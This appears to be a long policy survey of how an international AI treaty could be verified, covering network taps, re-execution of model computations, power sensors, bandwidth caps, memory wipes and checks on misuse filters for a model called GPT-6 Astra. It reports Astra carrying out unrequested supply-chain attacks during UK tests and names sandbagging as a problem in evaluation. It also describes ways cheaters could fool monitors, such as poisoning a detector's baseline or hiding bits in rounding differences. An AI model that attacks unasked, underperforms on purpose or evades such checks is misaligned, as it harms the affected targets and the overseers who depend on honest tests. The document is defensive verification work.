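Companies could keep running existing models at declared sites, and anyone could run a downloaded model on a cluster too small to register. Users could write new prompts because these don't change a model's weights, but the technical body would watch for prompts that made existing models much more capable. People could train small models freely, and factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips.

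The draft permits all this on the grounds that existing models, as of August 2025, did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement may be out of date. Anthropic's 14-day limit on using new frontier models for AI research suggests that at least one developer takes the possibility of such a speed-up seriously.

If such a model exists, the 16-chip line is too high. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett gives the weights of the top open models as about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so an unregistered cluster could hold one of these models. Governments would have to check what even small clusters were running. Interviewing human researchers would also be much less useful, because the model could do some of their work.

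Models can also get better results without further training by working on a problem for longer, and the draft's FLOP limits don't cover this. This gap may matter less if dangerous improvements take a lot of computing, because, as Barnett points out, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

### Changing the limits when algorithms improve

The MIRI team allows for the possibility that a research ban would work imperfectly. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored band to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, and could then tighten the limits. If efficiency still improved threefold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to remain equally strict, which is close to the level at which monitoring begins.

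In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change, so either could let it lapse if it thought the new limit too strict or wanted something in return. Lowering a limit would not affect models that developers had already trained.

### Training spread over many small sites

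The draft also prohibits developers from dividing a large run among clusters that are each too small to register. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together on a job, however far apart they are. States may not split up clusters or move chips to escape registration.

The problem is detecting violations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that training spread over clusters below the registration threshold could exceed the draft's limit. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, proposes that states register clusters by memory as well as computing power, because a site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. He also recommends tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers.

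Governments could instead lower the registration threshold or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett warns that a lower threshold would make monitoring more intrusive, and that a skilled cheat might disguise the traffic. The draft's ban on new research into distributed training would help only with methods that nobody has published yet.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment. It suggests that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving, well before a halt of several decades would end. Rahman's amendment might delay this, but the main defence would still be a research ban that is hard to check.

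### The costs

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, that the United States would lose its lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspectors might also leak sensitive information. Scher compares the industry at stake with the one affected by the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFCs to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Annual sales and share value aren't directly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much opposition to expect.

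The drafters also accept that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and control data centres. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries as safeguards. This answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly likely without a treaty, because otherwise the surveillance would bring much less benefit.

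To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, which would mean giving up most of its AI industry.

Even members in good standing could lose the use of their chips. If the technical body decided that it couldn't tell whether a site was doing forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stayed off. The better inspectors are at telling workloads apart, the more of today's AI people could keep using.

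## Checking what declared chips are running

Inspectors need evidence from inside a data centre to tell permitted work from forbidden work, but the owner has secrets to protect. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a way to get this evidence. It assumes that the prover, the side being inspected, may be a government secretly working with all its companies to break the rules. It also assumes that the verifier, the side inspecting, may be another such group hoping to use the inspection equipment to steal the prover's models and data.

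The design assumes that a government that cheats wants to stay hidden. An openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, but a government that cheats in secret loses the benefits of the agreement if inspectors catch it once. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating by checking a small random sample of the work.

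### One request, from the chips to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot that runs on a few hundred chips at a declared site. Guards and sensors make sure these chips can communicate with the outside only through links fitted with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. The question and the answer both travel over such a link, mixed with file transfers, engineers' remote sessions and other customers' traffic.

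The tap cuts the traffic into groups of packets, without interpreting it, and computes a hash of each group. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the hash, but in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same one. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch of it was. This commits the prover to its records, because if it later changed the customer's question, the hash would no longer match the verifier's copy.

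Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one for this question. The prover must supply the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hash, runs the same model on the same question and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then looks for violations, such as a model that is not on the approved list. If the clusters agree, the facility releases a verdict. When nothing is wrong, the verdict may consist only of the hashes the verifier asked about.

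If the prover can't produce the traffic, it fails the check outright. If re-execution gives a different result, investigators must find out whether someone lied or equipment malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ from each other, no verdict leaves the facility and investigators look into why. Cankaya doesn't specify what these investigations would involve, but says both governments must agree on the procedure in advance.

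### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

The verifier can't rely on a tap that the prover made. The prover has just as much reason to distrust a tap from the verifier, since that tap would handle all the customers' data. Cankaya advises the two governments against trying to design one chip that both trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

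In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own chips, and both sides inspect the simple optical parts that control where data goes. One such part is a fibre splitter, which is made by fusing strands of glass and sends the same light down two cables. The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sends only those hashes.

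A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. Before the light leaves the site, the prover's equipment therefore converts it to an electrical signal and back at randomised times. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment hasn't altered the hashes.

Re-execution needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to secure fully. The verifier can still use untrusted chips if it gives them the input but not the recorded output. Without that output, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. A much simpler device that the verifier trusts then compares the chip's output with the recorded one.

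*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. It covers only models that serve outside customers, and it doesn't address re-execution or how to guard the building. Training is harder to tap because the chips exchange far more data with one another. Inspectors would have to treat a whole training cluster as one unit, or put taps on its fastest internal links, where they could probably record only random samples of the traffic.

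Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors, and engineers to be able to install it within weeks or months. Most of the parts exist, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps. But nobody has built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic using fixed circuits alone. The most advanced version runs on a reprogrammable switch, and a treaty would probably need something harder to tamper with.

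### What a random sample can prove

If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
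| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a verifier needs no more checks for a huge data centre than for a small one. But a small fraction of a large fleet's records can still be a large number. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks found nothing wrong, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the records were false. Up to 17 million records a day could still be false, which is more than enough to hide small-scale misuse.

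Repeating the audit raises the chance of catching a prover that keeps cheating. If the prover falsifies 0.01% of its records every day, 3,000 checks a day have a 26% chance of catching it on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which records the verifier will choose, and that checking a false record always reveals that it's false. Most importantly, it assumes that the records are complete, because even a large sample can't include a workload that left no record.

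Taps produce complete records only if data can't leave by another route, such as radio signals, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks that shielding, filters and jamming could keep these leaks below kilobits per second, but that stopping them altogether would be much harder. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But that rate also allows about 125 characters of text a second, which is faster than most people read. This limit would protect the weights and prevent most covert training, but a few people could still secretly use the model as a chatbot.

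The verifier could also look for missing records by comparing the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the same time. Cankaya says others are working on this kind of accounting but have not yet published it.

### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

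An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Different orders can produce tiny rounding differences. Two words are often almost equally likely to come next in an answer, and a rounding difference can then change which one the model outputs. The rest of the answer may differ as a result.

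If the verifier accepts near matches, a cheat can hide information in the small differences. For example, when two words are almost equally likely, software could pick one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. Karvonen et al. (2025) and Rinberg et al. (2025) proposed statistical tests that limit how much information someone can hide this way. Cankaya (2026) objects in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these tests can't reduce the amount to zero, and tries to reproduce the original computation exactly instead.

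Cankaya ran Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and other models on rented Nvidia GPUs with unmodified software, mostly on inputs of about 10,000 tokens. The results matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards, whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips were the same. Some models with weights stored as integers were exceptions because the software let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Switching to a different software routine solved the problem.

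Batch size is the only condition that matters and changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to log just one extra integer each time it ran the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier wouldn't need the same kind of GPU. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, though one covered the whole model. Cankaya has not yet tried to make the program fast.

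Exact matching may be harder on other systems. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that, with the same model and input, 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs gave different tokens from the first run. The paper traces the variation to the order of operations on the GPU but doesn't identify the routine responsible. If a verifier demanded exact matches from that system, 3,000 honest samples would produce about 600 false alarms. Governments would probably have to require software they had already tested for this purpose. They could also require routines that give the same result at every batch size. Cankaya reports that one such set, from Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, reduced output by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 models.

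Rounding also makes it harder to confirm which model is running. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and a verifier may want to check that the compressed version came from an approved original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that the result of this compression depends on the settings of the software that performs it, and that none of 198 published models recorded all the settings a verifier would need. The paper's tests could distinguish random tampering from rounding differences only above a minimum level, which was as high as 0.2% of the weights, or 200 million weights in a model with 100 billion. The tests missed a targeted change to the part of the model that converts words into numbers. The verifier can avoid this problem by approving the exact compressed file, but then someone has to evaluate each new compressed version.

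For training, exact re-execution is harder still, because optimised training software makes the order of operations difficult to repeat. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing the gradients, the adjustments each training step makes to the weights, and accepting differences up to a boundary measured on honest runs. This is easier to introduce than exact replay, but it again lets a cheat deviate within that boundary.

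### The three hardware layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

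The report draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It outlines a plausible solution to every technical problem it identifies, but concludes that states could probably get round all three hardware layers until engineers make much more progress.

Other proposals limit the data that chips can exchange, check what they hold in memory, or replace re-execution with mathematical proofs. These methods differ a lot in what they require each side to trust:

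| Method | Hardware each side must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and re-execution | Its own chips, plus optical parts that both inspect | Target of 1% to 10% of the price of monitored hardware | Most parts exist, but not the full system |
| Security features in chips | The chipmaker's hardware | Some chips may need replacing | Usable for less sensitive work |
| Power and current sensors | The verifier trusts its own sensors | Sensors, and staff to investigate alarms | Laboratory tests |
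| Bandwidth limits | The verifier trusts the limiter or the prover's network reports | Low, if lawful work fits within the limit | Small prototypes |
| Memory checks | The verifier trusts its own timing device | Minutes to hours of downtime | Early experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Its own computers | Minutes to hours of computing per proof | Slow demonstrations on models of up to 70 billion weights |

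### Security features inside the chips

Some chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement of what code they are running. Attestation could give inspectors the most detailed view of a chip's work, and it needs no extra devices. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker and its suppliers. China would have to believe that the American government couldn't persuade or force Nvidia to help forge an attestation. Cankaya doubts that rivals would accept that risk.

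The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips good enough for less sensitive computations on a limited scale. For extremely sensitive computations, it says governments would need to invest seriously in data centre security.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent trial of the technology between parties that wanted it to work. In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without revealing its questions to Google or seeing the model's weights. Both sides used attestation to approve the code, and the encrypted questions and weights then went into a secure area of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. A government trying to cheat would be a much harder test, especially if it owned the building and had months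 to experiment on identical chips.

Two methods reduce the amount of secure hardware needed to verify an AI computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that runs the main computation on ordinary chips and records hashes of the results between blocks of the model's layers. A client can later choose a block for a secure processor to recompute. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a secure processor checks part of the GPU's work within a numerical tolerance. On a 14-billion-weight model, these checks were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the calculations. With either method, the verifier still has to trust whoever made the secure processor.

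### Power and current sensors

Baker and colleagues would use sensors mainly to check that the records are complete. Inspectors would estimate from a site's power use how much computing it had done, subtract the work that re-execution had confirmed, and investigate any large remainder. They would need a good model of how much power each kind of work should take.

Sensors may also be able to recognise training directly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Without being given any examples of training, a program learned what the declared work looked like, including idle periods, and flagged anything else.

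The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, such as by running it beside ordinary inference or varying the timing of its steps. On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training among inference, and the program detected all 188 that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 100,000 chips had the same rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about eleven an hour. Inspectors would need an automatic follow-up, such as re-executing the work the chip was doing at the time.

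Kimpson's method was designed to avoid a weakness of earlier ones, which learned to recognise training from examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's 2026 classifier was 97% accurate on kinds of model that were not in its training data, and that Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of GPU. Both did worse when the operator diluted low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to a model. Detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari also used measurements reported by the chip itself, so a verifier would have to trust the prover's hardware.

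The main weakness of Kimpson's method is the recording of declared work. The monitor uses 28 minutes of this recording to set how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to those 28 minutes, detection of one disguised training run fell to zero, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on lawful work. Testing the monitor with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the monitor still detected more than 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need an independent way to check what the chip is doing during the recording.

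The experiment used one chip, a small model (168 million weights) and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers using one meter outside the chips to look for the regular rhythm of training steps across a whole data centre. It also estimates what an operator would have to spend to hide that rhythm. All its data come from a mathematical model of power use, so the method still has to be tried at a real site.

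### Limits on bandwidth

Governments could make large training runs impractical instead of working out what the chips are doing. Copies of a model that train together must constantly exchange gradients, while copies that only answer questions exchange little data with one another.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two connected machines with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. Generating images used more bandwidth than generating text or short videos, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. They conclude that a cap of 1 megabyte per second would have allowed all their inference workloads but prevented the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

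DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, has 671 billion weights, and its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a machine would need more than 15 days to send them once, whereas ordinary training sends them at every step, perhaps every ten seconds.

A cheat could exchange updates less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for many steps before it shares what it has learned. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send under the cap. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 500 steps would take about 83 minutes and the exchange would take another 15 days, so training would be nearly 300 times slower. If engineers also learned to compress the updates a hundredfold without harming the model, training would be only about four times slower.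 The value of a cap depends heavily on progress in distributed training, which the verifier can't control.

The cap also has to allow lawful work. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap in the experiment, so the rules would need an exception for it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a large machine with 72 GPUs might send 1.4 megabytes of text per second at full speed, slightly above the cap that worked for their small machines.

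In this prototype, the prover installed the monitoring software on its own machines and vouched for the results. A treaty would need a separate physical device to limit the traffic, and inspections to check that no cable bypassed it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that engineers could make such limiters secure within a year, with caps as low as 100 kilobits per second. Unlike taps, limiters don't need to record what customers write, which might make them easier for both governments to accept.

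### Checks on memory

A verifier can also test what a machine is storing by asking for a randomly chosen piece of data and timing the answer. Cankaya estimates that a machine's main memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one to two microseconds for another machine's memory and several microseconds for even a very fast disk. A late answer suggests that the data was somewhere else.

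Inspectors could use this to erase a machine's memory. They would fill all of it with random data and then ask for pieces of that data to confirm that no room was left for anything else. If they did this regularly, a covert training run would keep losing its progress. The machine can't do useful work during the wipe, which Cankaya expects to take tens of minutes for fast memory and hours for disks.

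As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can use timing to tell one server's memory from another's. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that a wipe would also have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to remove saved models reliably, and doubts that this is practical. In a rack with 100 terabytes of storage, the remaining 0.01% would be 10 gigabytes, enough for a model with 10 billion one-byte weights.

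### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, so neither side needs the isolated facility or has to trust the other's chips. But the standard methods reveal the model's architecture, which a company may also want to keep secret.

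Many researchers think these proofs take too much computation for large models, but with sampling, the prover needs to prove only the few records that the verifier chooses. Cankaya uses results from zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs a day, which is a tiny share of a fleet of 200,000. If proving time continued to grow as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model a hundred times larger would need about 280 GPUs.

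*Seal, Then Sample* shows that this may be optimistic. Its method divides the computation into chunks, commits the prover to all of them and then proves a few. In a run with 163 chunks, preparing the model took 5.4 hours and each answer took another 13.9 hours. Proving 3,000 answers a day at that rate would occupy more than 1,700 machines. However, the machine spent 97% of the 13.9 hours repeating the inference in whole numbers, so faster software for that step could greatly reduce the total time. Committing to the chunks and proving five of them took only 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds.

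Proving five chunks is enough to catch a prover that used a completely different model, because every chunk would be wrong. If the prover had altered only one chunk, five chunks chosen at random would include it about 3% of the time.

These proofs use whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally calculate with rounded fractions, so a proof may describe a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Cankaya suggests proving a simulation of the chip's exact rounding, but nobody knows how much more computation this would require.

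Training is harder to check. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as needing too much compute for routine large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the common view that such proofs are impractical for frontier training. Even a proof that needed little compute would not rule out missing records, because it shows only that a declared computation was correct, and the chips could also have done undeclared work.

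### Changes since Plan A

Plan A's verification design, published in July 2026, combines limits on the links between racks with memory wipes, taps and re-execution. Some more recent proposals would use these parts differently.

Cankaya treats memory checks as an optional addition to taps, while *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* rates memory wipes as the least practical of the methods it compares. According to the paper, re-execution is probably achievable within a year, but engineers might not be able to keep hidden messages below 1% of the traffic. It expresses the most confidence in removing the links between machines or limiting their bandwidth. A government in a hurry could therefore start with those and add re-execution later.

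Cankaya's design also protects more secrets. Plan A makes most research public, so little would be lost if the isolated facility leaked an algorithm. Cankaya wants only a verdict to leave the facility, which must therefore guard against leaks of even a few bits. That requirement makes the design harder to build, but it could serve an agreement between governments that refused Plan A's transparency.

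*Seal, Then Sample*, published in September, and Kimpson's experiment in November offer possible replacements for parts of the system. Sampled proofs could replace re-execution if they became much faster. Inspectors could use current sensors to detect training between random checks, but the sensors would not reveal what a model was saying to its users.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, an engineering company, has made prototypes of some of the equipment, including physical network taps and bandwidth limiters. The limiters work on individual trays of servers and use separate network processors, which is closer to what a treaty would need than software on the prover's machines. Amodo also hosted the GPU for Kimpson's experiment.

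Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for more teams to build competing systems. It also calls for a red team that would try to defeat these systems, with authority over the tests and the right to publish failures. Such a team could try the attacks that the early experiments left out. The operator in Kimpson's experiment never adjusted its training to fool the detector, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only one method of training with less communication. A government would have the time and money to try many more attacks on its own copies of the equipment before risking one at a declared site.

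## Verifying safeguards against misuse in deployed models

Plan A's approved list for inference data centres covers the code that runs a model as well as the weights. Its main purpose is to prevent training on chips meant for inference, but regulators could also use it to limit misuse. If they approve a model only together with its filters, a company that switches the filters off is running unapproved code.

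The MIRI draft depends less on such rules. Scher and colleagues list misuse by malicious actors among the risks they want to avoid, but they rely mainly on halting AI progress. Halting progress looks like a weaker remedy now than in 2025, because the models already in use have become much better at cyberattacks. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of current and former American decision-makers by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72% ranked misuse among their top three concerns about AI and national security.

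### What OpenAI promised about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after naming it the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety rules. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company plans to widen access and loosen some of the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

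The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed such unrequested attacks in 6.3% of runs. The test measured unprompted behavior, but a model that can complete such an attack unasked could presumably complete one at a criminal's request.

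Suppose China wanted proof that OpenAI was keeping its promise. It would need evidence for four claims:

1. The chips are running the approved version of Astra.
2. The filters check every request and answer from ordinary users.
3. Only the declared testers have the full cyber functions.
4. Nobody has copied the weights to a place without filters.

The United States would want the same evidence from Chinese companies.

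### Checking the model and its filters

The two governments would first agree on exactly what they were approving, which would have to include the weights, the filters, their settings and the program that connects them. A hash of the weights isn't enough, because it doesn't cover the filters' settings. A typical filter scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so an operator could leave the filter running and raise the threshold until it blocked nothing.

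The isolated facility could then repeat the whole sequence for a sampled request, in which the filter scores the request, the model writes an answer, and the filter scores the answer. If the customer received something that the filter should have blocked, the company has broken the rules. A filter may also use earlier messages or the user's history, so the company would have to keep these too. Cankaya intends the tap-based system for this kind of check. Its uses include confirming that a site runs only approved models and scaffolds (the software around a model), and only for purposes that the agreement doesn't forbid.

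Company logs offer an easier check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record the purpose and computing time of every workload. Their example log includes a misuse filter that reads 41 million tokens, the same number as one of the customer workloads. An auditor could compare the filter and customer totals for a whole site. If customers exchanged 100 billion tokens with the model and the filters read only 90 billion, a tenth of the traffic went unfiltered. Matching totals would be weaker evidence, because a company could feed its filters harmless text to make up the difference.

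Employees might also report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. An operator could hardly switch off the filters for millions of users without its engineers noticing, but a secret exemption for one intelligence agency might need only two or three accomplices.

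The hardware for these checks isn't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. An agreement on safeguards couldn't start with a shutdown, since its purpose is to let people use the models. It would have to start with human audits, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists among the available methods, and the auditors would need considerable access to the company being audited.

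### Which users are exempt

OpenAI could prove the third claim by giving the verifier a list of exempt accounts. It would probably refuse, because the list would reveal to a rival government who tests and defends American computer systems.

OpenAI could instead commit to the list without revealing it. For each account, it would combine the name with a secret random number and give the verifier the hash of the result. Without the random number, the verifier could hash likely names and look for matches. If a sampled answer had bypassed the filters, the isolated facility would check whether the account was on the list and report only yes or no. The verifier would also know the length of the list, and could ask why if it grew from 200 accounts to 20,000.

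This method identifies accounts rather than people. If a tester shared a password or passed answers to somebody else, no device in the data centre would detect it, so the verifier would have to trust OpenAI's identity checks or send people to audit those checks. OpenAI also plans to admit more users and relax some filters, so the governments would need to agree on a procedure for such changes. Without one, every planned change would look like a violation.

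### What random checks would miss

Cankaya's example fleet handles 17 billion requests a day, so with 3,000 checks a day, each record has about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of being sampled. The table shows what that implies over a year, assuming that an average answer is 1,000 tokens long (about 4 kilobytes of text) and that checking a false record always exposes it.

| What the prover hides | False records in a year | Chance of detection |
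|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion one-byte weights, sent out disguised as answers | 250 million | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 unfiltered answers a day | 3.65 million | 47% |
| 100 unfiltered answers a day | 36,500 | 0.6% |
| One conversation with 20 unfiltered answers | 20 | 1 in 280,000 |

Random checks protect a model's weights much better than they prevent misuse. Stealing the weights takes the same number of false records at any speed, so working slowly doesn't help a thief avoid detection. But a person who wants help with a weapon may need only one conversation, which random checks could miss.

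The verifier could catch more by running the filter again on all the traffic. If the filter has a billion weights and the model has 100 billion, this takes about 1% of the model's computing, or roughly 2,000 of the 200,000 GPUs in Cankaya's fleet. The facility would compare the filter's decisions with what the company delivered, so it wouldn't count the filter's mistakes as violations. But it would have to process everybody's conversations instead of a few thousand a day, which would make any leak from the facility far more serious.

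### Keeping the weights from being copied

Anyone with a copy of Astra's weights could run it without the filters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes taps that record a cluster's traffic. If OpenAI could account for all the traffic recorded by taps like these, the verifier would have good evidence that nobody had sent the weights out over the site's cables. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out.

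The evidence covers only the sites that have taps, and only the time since engineers installed them. OpenAI offers Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as well as its own, so several companies' data centres probably hold copies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can avoid location-based checks by renting data centres in other countries. An agreement would therefore have to forbid companies from moving a restricted model's weights outside declared sites, even to serve an honest customer.

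Companies probably can't keep a determined government out of their systems on their own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's finding that it may be impossible without government help to stop states from stealing weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, they bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government plants a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind competitors that don't.

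A treaty could help with the second problem by setting the same standard for everyone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies work with the government's AI testing centre to agree on guidelines for protecting weights, then test them in a government facility. Foreign inspectors would make the weights harder to protect, since they might work for the government most likely to steal them.

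### Whether the safeguards work

All four claims could be true of a filter that hardly stops anyone. Baker and colleagues distinguish between proving that a state follows a technical rule and showing that the rule achieves its purpose. A verifier might confirm that a model scored below the limit on a test of dangerous skills and still need a separate analysis to decide whether that limit made anyone safer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can check, now or soon, whether a developer followed its declared procedures for safety tests and safeguards, but that check wouldn't show whether the procedures achieve their purpose.

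Testing a safeguard means trying to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the safeguards were getting stronger. The experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A working day of expert effort is a serious obstacle for most people but not for an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group. The institute's simulated attacks with Astra don't show how strong Astra's cyber filters are, because the model ran without them.

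No developer could guarantee an unbreakable filter, so a treaty would need to require something more modest. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring tests of how much a new frontier model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk was too high, the developer would have to reduce it, and show this with further tests, before releasing the model widely. For filters, the parties could specify how much effort testers must spend trying to break them. A joint team might get 200 hours with each new model, and the company could release it if the team found no reliable way past the filters.

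Passing such a test would be useful evidence but far from proof. If a million users each spent an hour trying, they would put in 5,000 times as many hours as the team, though with less skill on average. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the filters. A rival government's testers would have a reason to keep quiet about any weakness they found, because their own government could use it.

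A model can spoil a test by deliberately performing badly, known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open problems in evaluation. They also recommend keeping the content of tests secret while opening the testing equipment to both sides. A company that knew the questions could train its filter to block those and little else. Confidential computing could hide the questions from the company, as it did in AVERI's trial with Google, though perhaps not from a government.

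### Open-weight models and personal devices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a verifier can no longer check how people run the model. Users can run it on their own chips, leave out the filters and train away its refusals.

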